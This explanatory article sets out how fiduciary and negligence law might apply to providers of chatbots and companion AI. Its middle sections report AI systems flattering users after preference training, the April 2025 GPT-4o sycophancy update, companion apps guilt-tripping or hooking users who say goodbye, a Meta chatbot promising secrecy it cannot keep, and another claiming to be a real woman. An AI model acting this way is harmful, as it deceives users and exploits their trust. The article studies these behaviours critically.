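# Fiduciary duties and duties of care for conversational AI

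## What fiduciary duty and duty of care mean

Conversational AI is software that holds open-ended dialogue in ordinary language. It includes both general assistants, such as ChatGPT, and companion chatbots, which companies design or market as a friend, partner or source of emotional support. People ask these systems about money, health and love. The company behind such a system, its provider, decides how warmly it answers, what it remembers and what it recommends, and often has a financial interest in those decisions.

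Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what AI providers owe their users. Some would make providers fiduciaries, who must put another party's interests before their own, as trustees and lawyers must. Others think the ordinary legal duty to take reasonable care is enough. Others would treat a harmful chatbot as a defective product and ban particular features, and some hold that adults who choose to talk to software need no special protection from it. All of them use terms from older law that are easy to confuse.

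A hypothetical case helps distinguish the two duties. A woman has used the same AI assistant for eight months and has told it about her debts and poor sleep. One evening she asks it whether she should take out a loan. The provider earns a referral fee from one lender and judges its design teams by how many people return to the assistant each day. She could not learn either fact from the conversation.

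The loan case is plausible. In January 2026 OpenAI decided to introduce advertising on ChatGPT, which Goutbeek (2026), writing for the European Policy Centre, calls a turning point for AI governance in Europe. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, imagines a very similar case in which a user asks a platform funded by payday lenders for advice on small-business loans.

### Why doctors, lawyers and trustees owe loyalty

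A fiduciary is a party who has undertaken to act for someone else, the beneficiary, and owes that person loyalty. Trustees, lawyers and company directors are standard examples, and American writers usually add doctors.

All of these people exercise discretion over something that belongs to someone else. A trustee picks investments and a surgeon recommends an operation, but the beneficiary or patient lives with the result. A contract can't specify the right decisions in advance, because the client is paying for judgment. Clients also have trouble checking that judgment. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, an article on online privacy, the legal scholar Jack Balkin (2015) writes that clients depend on professionals' expertise, cannot easily observe what they do, and hear from the professionals themselves that they should have confidence in them. A dishonest doctor could sell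 a patient an expensive and useless treatment, and the patient might never find out.

A fiduciary relationship requires an undertaking as well as discretion and vulnerability. An undertaking is an express or implied commitment to act in the other person's interest, on which that person reasonably relies. A lawyer makes this commitment when taking on a client. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, the philosopher Lange (2026) points out that employers are not fiduciaries, even though they have a great deal of discretion over their employees' lives. Employers hire people to serve the business, without committing to act in the employees' interest.

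Several duties follow from the undertaking, and loyalty is the central one. A fiduciary may not put her own interests, or a third party's, above the beneficiary's. She has a conflict of interest whenever her own gain could sway the judgment she is supposed to make for him. The fiduciary duty of care requires her to bring adequate skill and knowledge to decisions that affect him. On Lange's account, this includes a duty to find things out, so a fiduciary who could have learned something relevant and did not bother is in breach even if her decision turns out well. Confidentiality means that she may not pass on what the beneficiary has told her or use it against him. Candour means telling him the material facts he needs to protect himself, starting with her own conflicts.

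If the provider in the loan case were a fiduciary, taking the referral fee could breach its duty of loyalty, and not telling the woman about the fee could breach its duty of candour. It could also breach its fiduciary duty of care if it had never checked what its assistant tells people in debt. Selling a lender information about the woman's money worries would breach its duty of confidentiality.

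### A wrong without a loss

Suppose a trustee invests £100,000 of a child's trust money in a company, which secretly pays her £5,000 for bringing in the investment. Even if the child's holding doubles in value and nobody is worse off, the trustee has done wrong and owes the child the £5,000. Lange gives a similar example, in which a trustee profits personally from a successful venture, and argues that the wrong lies in the conflict of interest behind her decision, whatever the result.

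English judges have enforced this rule for three centuries. The founding case is *Keech v Sandford* (1726), in which a trustee held the lease of a market's profits for a child. When the landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, the trustee took it himself. The judge did not accuse him of fraud but made him hand over the benefit, while conceding that it might seem hard that a trustee should be "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease".

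Lord Briggs gives the standard reason for strict fiduciary rules in the UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), which is to keep people who have promised single-minded loyalty from giving in to temptation. English law therefore bars fiduciaries from entering a position where their interest and duty may conflict. A closely related rule bars them from keeping a profit made from their position. Neither rule applies if the beneficiary gives fully informed consent. Fiduciaries can't defend themselves by arguing that they would have done the same anyway, because a court would have to guess what would have happened.

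*Rukhadze* tested that last point. Three men had left businesses to which they owed fiduciary duties and taken over a lucrative opportunity, recovering a dead Georgian businessman's scattered assets for his family. They asked the UK Supreme Court to consider whether they would have earned the same sum had they behaved properly, but the court kept the old rule. The trial judge had put their profit at $179 million and allowed them a quarter of it for their work and skill, so they had to pay about $134 million.

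### How the general duty of care differs

Nearly everyone owes a duty of care, though most people owe no one fiduciary loyalty. Drivers, builders and manufacturers must take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, even to people who have never trusted or met them. To succeed in a negligence claim, a claimant normally has to show that the defendant owed her this duty, breached it by failing to take reasonable care, and so caused her an injury of a kind for which courts award damages.

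Motive hardly matters in negligence. A driver who looks at his phone and hits a cyclist has done wrong, however kind he is. The remedies also differ. Damages in negligence aim to put the claimant where she would have been without the wrong, so she normally receives nothing if it left her no worse off. A disloyal fiduciary must hand over his profit whether or not the beneficiary lost anything.

The shared word "care" causes some confusion, because fiduciaries can be careless as well as disloyal, and a claim for compensation for carelessness again depends on loss. Law Journals' *Daniel & anr v Tee & ors* (2018) reports a case about trustees who followed a growth-based investment strategy that, the court held, no prudent trustee could have chosen. The claimants still could not prove that the trustees' breaches had lost them money, so they could show no loss for the trustees to make good, whereas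 the trustee with the £5,000 has to pay even though she made her beneficiary richer.

If the lender who pays the fee in the loan case also offers the best loan on the market, and the woman borrows and repays without trouble, she has no negligence claim worth bringing. But if the provider were her fiduciary, it would still owe her the fee, unless she had agreed to the arrangement with full knowledge of it. If there is no fee, but the assistant recommends a ruinous loan because nobody tested the assistant on people in debt, the provider has failed to take care, and she has suffered a loss.

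The daily-use target fits less neatly. It gives the provider a reason to keep her talking when she should be asleep, which is a conflict of interest on any reading, but there is no payment from a lender that a court could simply order the provider to pass on.

Loyalty and care are also less distinct in litigation than in textbooks. *Against Fiduciary Utopianism*, an article on doctors' conflicts of interest, argues that claims about loyalty and claims about care tend to converge in court, that litigants focus on settling, and that judges seldom enforce the high standard fiduciaries are supposed to meet. It concludes that adding fiduciary duties to more relationships can get in the way of narrower rules that would work better.

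### Fiduciary by category and fiduciary on the facts

Some roles, such as trustee, company director and business partner, carry fiduciary duties automatically, so a court doesn't need to ask how much trust there was. Outside these settled categories, a court has to look at how the parties actually dealt with each other. Providers of conversational AI fit none of the categories, so unless a legislature creates a new one, a user who wanted to call her provider a fiduciary would have to argue from the facts of their dealings.

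A British case about car loans, *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Ltd* (UK Supreme Court, 2025), shows how hard that can be. Dealers had arranged loans for customers buying cars, and the lenders had paid the dealers commission. The dealers had either not disclosed the commission or said only that some might be payable. One buyer, Mr Johnson, borrowed £6,399 for a second-hand Suzuki, and his dealer received £1,650.95 in commission. The buyers' lawyers argued that a dealer who chooses a loan for a customer, knowing that the customer relies on the choice, must choose loyally.

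The court disagreed, holding that trust and dependence result from a fiduciary relationship and cannot create one. It said the relationship must come from an undertaking to set one's own interests aside, and no sensible onlooker would think a dealer had stopped trying to sell a car. Even a promise to look for the most suitable finance was not enough, because an offer to find the best deal is not an offer to act altruistically. The judges compared the dealer to a wine waiter who recommends a bottle. They also relied on Canadian and Australian decisions that had already refused to treat vulnerability as enough to create a fiduciary relationship.

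Mr Johnson still won compensation under an ordinary consumer statute, the Consumer Credit Act 1974, without relying on a duty of loyalty. The court found that his relationship with the lender was unfair, partly because of the size of the hidden commission, and ordered the lender to pay him a sum equal to the commission.

This precedent is awkward for the woman with the assistant, because she too trusts an intermediary that takes money from a lender. She could reply that the dealer was visibly selling something, while an assistant that has listened to her for eight months may not look like a salesman. She could also point out that the UK Supreme Court said the outcome might differ where the nature of a service means that only someone who puts personal interests aside can sensibly provide it. Lange would bring many assistants within fiduciary law, arguing that when a company designs a system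 to show concern for the user and invite her reliance, that design amounts to an undertaking by the company.

American writers tend to start from a looser definition of a fiduciary. Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar, stresses on his website TeachPrivacy that the list of fiduciary relationships is open, and he treats unequal power as central. If he is right, her dependence matters much more than the car buyers' did. Part of the dispute over chatbots is this older dispute about whether fiduciary duties come from having power over someone or from making a promise to them.

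### Who would owe the duty

The advice in the loan case comes from software, but a duty placed on the software would not help the woman. Software has no legal personality, so it cannot be sued or own assets from which to pay her. The provider, not the software, receives the referral fee, and people who work there decided to accept the fee and to reward their colleagues for daily use.

Erickson similarly argues that the obligation can rest on the companies that design and deploy the system, in answer to the objection that a tool, like a hammer or a stove, cannot be loyal. According to Marks in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Ian Ayres and Balkin have described AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and propose objective legal standards that do not require courts to inquire into mental state.

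Several companies may be involved in providing one assistant. For example, one may train the underlying model while another builds an app on it and signs the deal with the lender. Lange would assign duties according to what each company controls. Whoever sets the training objectives owes loyalty in setting them, whoever monitors the conversations owes care in monitoring them, and companies that share control share the duties. The account does not necessarily extend to people who download a model and run it on their own computers, because it is unclear whether anyone else still exercises discretion over them.

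### From internet providers to chatbots

On TeachPrivacy, Solove traces the idea that a digital company might be a fiduciary to the Canadian scholar Ian Kerr, who argued in 2001 that some relationships between online service providers and their users had all the elements of a fiduciary one. Solove reached a similar view in *The Digital Person* (2004) without knowing of Kerr's article. He had remembered from law school the American judge Benjamin Cardozo's 1928 remark that a trustee must meet a standard "stricter than the morals of the market place".

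Balkin gave the idea its usual name, "information fiduciaries". *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, a blog post (Balkin, 2014), notes that lawyers, doctors and accountants generally have no free-speech right to reveal their clients' secrets, and asks whether companies that collect sensitive personal data should be treated similarly. The full article appeared in a law review in 2016 and set off a long academic debate, in which Lina Khan and David Pozen became the best-known critics. Legislators and judges showed less interest, and Marks writes that the proposal "never took hold in law".

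Those writers were thinking of search engines and social networks, and worried mainly about what companies would do with personal data, but chatbots also give advice. Lange recounts that in 2025 Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling identified AI systems that advance a developer's interests at the user's expense as a distinct failure of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as they should, and that Noam Kolt analysed AI agents through the law and economics of agency. Then OpenAI and Anthropic launched features that let their chatbots analyse a person's medical records. The law professor Nita Farahany wrote, "Your doctor has a fiduciary duty to you. ChatGPT doesn't." Solove agreed on TeachPrivacy and called for regulators to finally treat technology companies as information fiduciaries, especially where people use AI for healthcare or therapy.

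The newer proposals change the grounds for the duty as well as its target. Erickson argued in July 2026 that the duty arises from human-like design that leads users to see the AI as an attentive adviser, as well as from the data a company holds. Marks defends fiduciary thinking and blames the original proposal's failure on the digital platforms it covered.

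## How conversational AI is built to win trust and persuade

Over eight months, the assistant in the loan case was patient with the woman, agreed with much of what she wrote and kept track of her debts between conversations. The provider's staff chose some of these qualities deliberately and produced others unintentionally through training. Choosing a quality for profit raises a question of loyalty, while failing to catch an unintended one looks more like carelessness.

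### Preference training and the pull towards agreement

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on people's judgments of its answers. In preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they like better. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kinds of answers raters tend to pick. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that score well.

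Raters can only reward what they notice and like. If they slightly prefer answers that confirm their opinions to answers that correct them, the reward model will score confirming answers higher, and the language model will learn to give them. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

A slight preference among raters can have a large effect on the model. Reward models commonly rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability P that a rater picks A is

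P = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Only the gap between the rewards matters. Solving for it gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)), the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater picks A.

Suppose a user is convinced that a bad business idea is good. The model can agree with him or answer accurately, and raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time. The reward gap in favour of agreeing is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

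Developers don't let the model chase reward without limit, because it could drift into strange text that happens to score well. They subtract a penalty that grows as the model departs from its original behaviour. Call the share of agreeing answers p₀ before training and p after it, and call the weight on the penalty β. Training then looks for the p that maximises

0.405 × p − β × [p × ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

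The first term is the extra reward from agreeing. The square bracket holds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The whole expression peaks where its slope is zero, which happens when

p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × exp(0.405/β)

So training multiplies the original model's odds of agreeing by exp(0.405/β), which is about 58 when the penalty weight β is 0.1. If the original model agreed 20% of the time, its odds of agreeing were 0.25. Training raises the odds to about 14.4, which means the model agrees about 94% of the time.

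Although the raters split six to four, the trained model agrees more than nine times in ten, because training pushes it towards the higher-scoring answer rather than towards the raters' proportions. A heavier penalty would limit this effect. With a weight of 1, the agreeing share would rise only from 20% to 27%. The mathematics does not inherently favour flattery. If raters had preferred the accurate answer by 60 to 40, the agreeing share would have fallen below 0.5% under the original penalty.

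Real training is much more complicated than this example, which allows only two answers to one question. The example also assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences exactly, that no other signal rewards accuracy, and that training continues until it reaches the best possible score. The 60%, the 20% and the 0.1 are illustrative, and a developer who stopped training early or checked answers against facts would get a different result.

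### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which some 500 million people were using each week. The release finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. On Sunday the company responded by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

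OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. It acknowledged that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

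The toy model above can show how such a shift might happen without anyone deciding that the AI should flatter people more. Suppose the main signal favours the accurate answer by 0.405, the thumbs signal favours the agreeing answer by the same amount, and the two weights add up to one. If the AI again starts out agreeing 20% of the time, with a penalty weight of 0.1, it ends up agreeing 10% of the time when the thumbs signal carries 40% of the weight, and 36% of the time when it carries 60%.

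OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The standard evaluation results looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, which it later called the wrong decision. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

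This is the company's own account, and a company would rather admit to a mistake than to a deliberate strategy, but the quick withdrawal is consistent with a mistake. A lawyer for an injured user would probably be more interested in OpenAI's admission that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", because it shows that the company had foreseen something like this effect, even though it had not intended it. The episode also shows a problem with using approval to measure whether a provider serves its users well, since the people who tried the flattering model approved of it.

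### Thirty-seven dark patterns

Designers call an interface a "dark pattern" when it tricks or pressures people into doing things they would not otherwise do. For example, a website banner may let people accept cookies with one click but require several to refuse them. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the American digital-rights organisation Center for Democracy & Technology, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) collected dark patterns that researchers had already named in games, shops, social media and elsewhere. They kept those relevant to chatbots, which left 37 patterns in five groups.

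| Group | One pattern in it | An example from a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | Default Sharing | ChatGPT saves chats unless the user deletes them or chooses a temporary chat |
| Informationally misleading design | Unrealistic Product Presentation | Replika, a companion app, advertises a companion "that truly cares" |
| User autonomy compromised for engagement | Gamification | Replika rewards users for logging in every day |
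| False social and emotional connection | Playacting | A companion chatbot discusses a film it "watched" |
| Incentivized and coercive monetization | Bait and Switch | Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that the user then could not view |

The number 37 doesn't measure how common these practices are, because Joshi and colleagues started from the literature and then looked for examples in news reports and their own trials of chatbots. They found no examples of some patterns. For instance, they know of no chatbot company that charges users to keep something they already have, such as stored memories, though they think one could.

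The taxonomy is also broad. One pattern, "Privacy Zuckering", means getting people to share more than they intended. The example is ChatGPT and Claude asking for room dimensions and a budget when a user wanted furniture advice, though any competent interior designer would ask the same questions. The report concedes that such questions can be helpful and says the danger is persistent requests from a product built to keep people talking.

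The category is broad partly because Joshi and colleagues define the patterns from the user's perspective, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. On an ordinary website, somebody decided where to put each button, but a statistical model generates a chatbot's words, so it may produce a manipulative sentence that nobody chose. Joshi and colleagues add, however, that some products show these patterns and others don't, which suggests that design choices often underlie them. A rough test for the features below is therefore whether somebody chose the effect and, if not, whether the provider could have avoided it.

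### Persona, voice and mirrored emotion

Providers choose how human their product seems. They can give it a name, a face, a life story and a warm or deferential tone. On Character.AI, which lets people create chatbots, a user can type in a celebrity's name and the platform fills in the profile, including a matching photo and voice. Kindroid, another companion app, set up social media accounts for its chatbots, where paying users can post on their companion's behalf.

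Companies have a commercial reason to make conversational AI seem human. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier research in which people disclosed more to human-like software, trusted it more and were more likely to comply with its requests. Knowing that a chatbot is a machine does not necessarily protect users. Drawing on decades of research on how people use computers, Joshi and colleagues argue that users can know this and still experience the exchange as socially real. Some users don't know they are talking to a chatbot. In a case that Joshi and colleagues take from press reports, a Meta chatbot repeatedly assured a 76-year-old man that he was talking to a real woman and gave him an address at which to visit her.

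A human-like manner can benefit users. A shy person may find it easier to practise a job interview with a friendly voice than with a form, and many people enjoy role-play and ask for it. The marketing is harder to excuse. Lange argues that a company makes an undertaking when it designs a system to show concern. This argument is easiest to apply to a slogan like Replika's, because people at the company wrote and approved it.

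Mirroring, in which a model's reply matches the user's mood, is less clearly a deliberate design choice. A model trained on human writing and human ratings tends to answer sadness with sympathy, because people write such replies and like reading them. In earlier work, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness, largely because users feel heard. But a model that mirrors a user's anger may make it worse, as the April 2025 version of GPT-4o did. OpenAI said at the time that its research on mirroring and emotional reliance was under way but not yet part of its pre-release checks.

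### Memory and personalisation

A language model does not remember past conversations by itself. The product makes it appear to by storing old chats or notes about the user and adding what seems relevant to the text the model works from. Someone who has explained her debts once doesn't have to repeat them, and advice on a loan should be better if it accounts for what she already owes.

The same record can help a provider persuade her. A system could learn which appeals work on a particular user and repeat them, or wait until the user is having a bad evening to show an offer. Joshi and colleagues include both possibilities in their taxonomy but say they have no evidence of companies deliberately exploiting users' vulnerable moments. Memory can also interact with preference training in unplanned ways. OpenAI has seen stored memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence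 of a general effect. One plausible reason is that a record of someone's opinions gives the model more to agree with.

Memory is useful to either side only if people confide things, and a chat window looks private. When Joshi and colleagues told Meta AI that they wanted to share a secret, its reply was "your secret's safe with me", and when they asked for a promise, it was "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul". But Meta does not let users opt out of having its models trained on their chats, and employees of chatbot companies may read conversations for safety checks or research.

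A lawyer who gave a client that assurance would be bound by it. Quite possibly, nobody at Meta approved the model's wording, which is what a friendly person would write in the same situation. But Meta decided how friendly the persona should be and what happens to the chats, and it could train the model not to make promises the company does not keep.

### Messages that arrive unprompted

The purpose of some features is documented. In the summer of 2025, Business Insider obtained guidelines from Alignerr, a data-labelling company that was helping Meta train chatbots to message users first. According to the guidelines, as quoted in Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the work, known internally as "Project Omni", would "provide value for users" and ultimately improve "re-engagement and user retention". Retention is an engagement metric, a measure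 of how much or how often people use a product.

Members of the public could build these chatbots with Meta's AI Studio. BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged* reproduces a sample message in which a persona called "The Maestro of Movie Magic" wishes the user a harmonious day, asks about newly discovered soundtracks and offers suggestions for a film night. Other messages would continue a past conversation, so the feature depends on memory.

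The Decoder reports that a Meta chatbot could message someone first only if that person had sent it at least five messages within 14 days, and could then send only one follow-up. Meta confirmed to Business Insider that it was working on this feature, according to Stuff (2025).

The limits make the feature less of a nuisance and also aim it at people who have already shown an interest in talking to the chatbot. Some of them may welcome the messages, such as someone learning Spanish who wants a daily reminder, or someone who mentioned a frightening hospital appointment and is glad to be asked how it went. The guidelines mention value for users and retention in the same sentence, and a message will often serve both. But a message can also improve retention by drawing in a user who would be better off asleep or out with friends, and a company that judges the feature by retention has no reason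 to notice the difference.

### Replies that delay a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a person. In three sets of real conversations, De Freitas and colleagues found that between 11% and 23% included an explicit farewell, and the share was over half among some of the longest. An app therefore often gets a clear signal that a user is leaving a few seconds before they go.

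The researchers then tested how six popular companion apps respond to that signal. The user in these conversations was GPT-4o, instructed to chat like a human, although the abstract describes 1,200 "real farewells". After four exchanges, the researchers sent a stock goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each app, and two of the researchers sorted the replies by hand.

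On five of the apps, 37.4% of 1,000 replies contained at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product run as a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies in 200 attempts. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer if left alone. About one in eight manipulative replies described holding the user back, for instance by grabbing an arm.

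Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without trying to keep them. It is harder to tell what the other companies intended, because nothing like the leaked Meta guidelines is available for them. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some platforms exploit the social ritual of saying goodbye. But on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, they talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a character written by its creator as a jealous lover may resist a goodbye without any instruction from the company. The companies would still have found the pattern easily if they had looked for it, since the researchers needed only a few messages per conversation.

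To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion chatbot they had built on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten more minutes. After a neutral farewell, participants sent 0.23 more messages on average and stayed 16 seconds. When the reply was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.60 messages and stayed 98 seconds. The neediest reply, in which the chatbot said it existed only for the user, had a much weaker effect, and participants sent 0.93 messages.

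Curiosity kept people in the conversation after the "before you go" line, and anger led some people to write back after the pushier replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of 250 participants who had kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters said again that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, including one who offered to come back after eight that evening. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the curiosity hook worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it does not seem to need a long relationship.

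The hook increased the number of messages about sixteenfold, but it added less than a minute and a half in a single paid session. The comparison also somewhat overstates the hook's effect, because a neutral goodbye closes the conversation, while almost any unfinished sentence, such as "one more thing", would draw a reply. The experiment could not show whether such lines add up to hours over several months of use.

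In the last experiment, which may matter more for the law, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people an exchange with a fictional app and asked, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using it. The reply that described grabbing the user's arm scored 74, against 46 for a neutral goodbye. The curiosity hook scored 43, which was not statistically different from the neutral goodbye. If real customers react the same way, their annoyance will push companies to drop the clumsy tactics but not the curiosity hook, which is the most effective one.

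General assistants have milder versions of the same thing. Joshi and colleagues reproduce ChatGPT answers that end with a teaser for something the user could learn by asking again. They also describe a ChatGPT notice that suggests a break after a long session and is meant to help people stop. The notice has a large black button reading "Keep chatting", while the way out is small plain text reading "This was helpful". Someone designed those buttons, whereas the model may have produced the teasers without being asked to.

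### Paid and self-interested recommendations

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan see them, but people on more expensive plans do not. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads the user has responded to. It labels ads as sponsored, separates them from the answer and promises that they do not influence its answers. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of clicks, but do not see the chats.

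The company also set some limits on ads at the start of the test. It does not show ads to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18, and it keeps ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". Its examples do not include debt. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

The test soon became a business, and by the end of August 2026 ChatGPT carried ads in Britain, Brazil, Japan and other countries. OpenAI had also announced their arrival in 31 European markets in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, from tens of thousands of advertisers. OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, so this is at most about a dollar per user a year, which leaves plenty of room to earn more. The company plans additional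 ad formats and buying options.

Google has moved in the same direction through search. In May 2026, Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) announced tests of new ad formats for AI Mode, the company's conversational search. Sood (2026), in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*, reports that in October Google extended ads in AI Mode to ten more countries, including India, Canada and Australia, and began showing them in the United States when users ask follow-up questions. Google's assistant Gemini may be next. Dosi (2026), in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, found a job listing at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, that points to plans for ads based on users' conversations.

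These labelled ads are much more honest than the secret referral fee in the loan case, because the woman would at least see that a lender had paid. They also help fund a free service for people who could not afford a subscription. In March OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. That could mean that the separation between ads and answers works, or that users have not thought much about it. Users cannot check from inside a conversation whether an answer is independent.

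The separation also leaves some conflicts of interest in place. The ads draw on the chats in which people confide, and longer conversations offer more places to put ads. OpenAI tells advertisers that they can reach people who are "actively exploring, comparing, and making decisions", which is also when people most need impartial advice. Experiments can measure how much AI systems actually change what people buy.

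A chatbot's recommendation can be skewed even without an ad. Joshi and colleagues point out that when ChatGPT suggests a product in an ordinary answer, the user rarely knows whether the suggestion comes from her stated preferences, a search index or a commercial relationship. They also cite Liang and colleagues (2025), who found that preference training can lead models to recommend products more warmly than their internal assessments support. So if a chatbot calls a loan an excellent choice, the reason might be that a lender paid for the sentence or that raters liked enthusiastic answers. The wording could be identical in both cases, but a court could take away a fee only if the lender had paid one.

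## The case for making providers fiduciaries of their users

The argument for treating technology companies as fiduciaries began with personal data. Balkin reasoned that a company holding a great deal of information about people has special power over them and therefore owes them duties. In a passage Solove quotes on TeachPrivacy, Balkin writes that information fiduciaries must act "in ways that do not harm the interests" of those people.

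Two other privacy scholars, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, turned the idea into a rule about design. Their duty of loyalty would stop companies from building digital tools or processing data in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them, though "only to the extent of their exposure". Under that rule, a company whose map app tracks a woman's movements would owe her loyalty regarding those movements but would have no duty to look after her savings.

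### Why chatbots may fit better than platforms

Marks thinks the information-fiduciary proposal failed because digital platforms lack three things that fiduciary law has always required: a defined purpose, a meaningful delegation from the user, and a vulnerability that comes from trust.

Someone scrolling through a social network has not asked the company to do anything in particular for her or handed over a decision, so it is hard to say what disloyalty to her would mean. The company may know a great deal about her, but she probably doesn't expect it to look after her. A patient differs from her in all these respects, and so does someone who asks an AI "therapist" whether to leave her husband. Marks points out that companies now routinely market AI systems as advisers, therapists, agents and companions, and that these systems cultivate the features that were missing from users' relationships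 with social networks.

Marks would make only some chatbot companies fiduciaries. A court would decide which ones by looking at how the company marketed and designed the system, how the system presented itself in conversation, and how people relied on it. The decision would be easy for a product sold as a therapist but hard for one to which users attribute an authority it never claimed. The duty would cover only the role the system took on. The company behind a "doctor bot" would have to be loyal in giving health advice, but it would not acquire every obligation of the medical profession.

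Within that role, loyalty would rule out self-dealing, kickbacks such as the referral fee in the loan case, and the exploitation of users' emotional reliance. Marks adds duties of confidentiality and care. The duty of care would require competence suited to the system's purpose and actual capabilities.

Marks argues that an AI system can create the duty by itself, through what it says and the trust it builds, and that the company deploying it is then responsible. This part of the account is new to fiduciary law. If a chatbot tells a lonely user that it only wants what is best for her, the company may owe her a duty even though no employee wrote or approved the sentence. The company chose to put the system in front of her and can retrain it, so this is less harsh than it may seem.

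General assistants are harder to fit into Marks's argument than companions are, because the same product writes limericks, fixes spreadsheets and discusses debt, and so has no single defined purpose. A court could look at each use separately, but the duty might then start and stop several times in one conversation.

### How Lange gets from control to duty

Lange relies less on a product's purpose than on what happens when someone keeps using it. The argument starts with the provider's discretion over how its assistant behaves, what persona it has, what it remembers and when it intervenes if a user seems to be in trouble. Those choices affect the user's mental health, judgment, time and attention, and the provider keeps making them for as long as she uses the product.

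The user is also badly placed to protect herself, because she cannot inspect the training data or the company's internal tests. She can change her settings, confide less or leave, but none of that protects her from a design decision made for reasons unrelated to her welfare. She has no power over the company comparable to its power over her.

A user's reliance then grows as she builds up a history with the assistant, adapts it to her habits and perhaps becomes fond of it. After eight months, the assistant used by the woman in the loan case has a record of her debts, which a competitor's product would have to build from the beginning.

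Lange accepts that none of this makes the provider a fiduciary without an undertaking, but argues that the assistant's design amounts to one. An assistant built for advice or companionship expresses attentiveness, constancy and concern, which invites the user to rely on the company's continuing judgment. Unlike doctors and teachers, who exercise discretion within a relationship whose terms they cannot change alone, an AI company sets the terms through its design and can revise them whenever it likes.

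According to Lange, an undertaking either exists or does not, and if it does, the duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour all apply. How much they require depends on what the system is for, how much disclosure and personalisation it invites, and how long the company designed it to be used. The provider of a companion owes its users more care and candour than the provider of a productivity tool. Lange thinks a general assistant also qualifies if someone has used it for months, given it custom instructions and trusted it with personal context.

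Loyalty and care work much as they do for a trustee, but candour requires more than disclosure in small print. A companion that promises always to be there misleads its user if the company has not committed to keeping it running. Candour also means telling users about changes. Lange cites research on a companion app whose users were not told about an update that altered their companions' behaviour. The share of posts about mental health in the users' online community then rose roughly fivefold. A company also cannot meet its duty by warning new users that the assistant tends to flatter, because people forget such warnings or assume that the compliment they have just received is an exception.

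Good faith limits why a company may change a system that people already use. Lange imagines a company that makes its assistant push back more often because it believes users will be better off. It announces and explains the change, and expects to lose engagement. The company has still imposed its own idea of a good life on people who signed up for something else, even though it was not greedy, careless or secretive. Lange would require it to justify the change with particular care and to consider leaving users a choice. A company may make changes to comply with the law, prevent abuse or protect children, if those are its real reasons.

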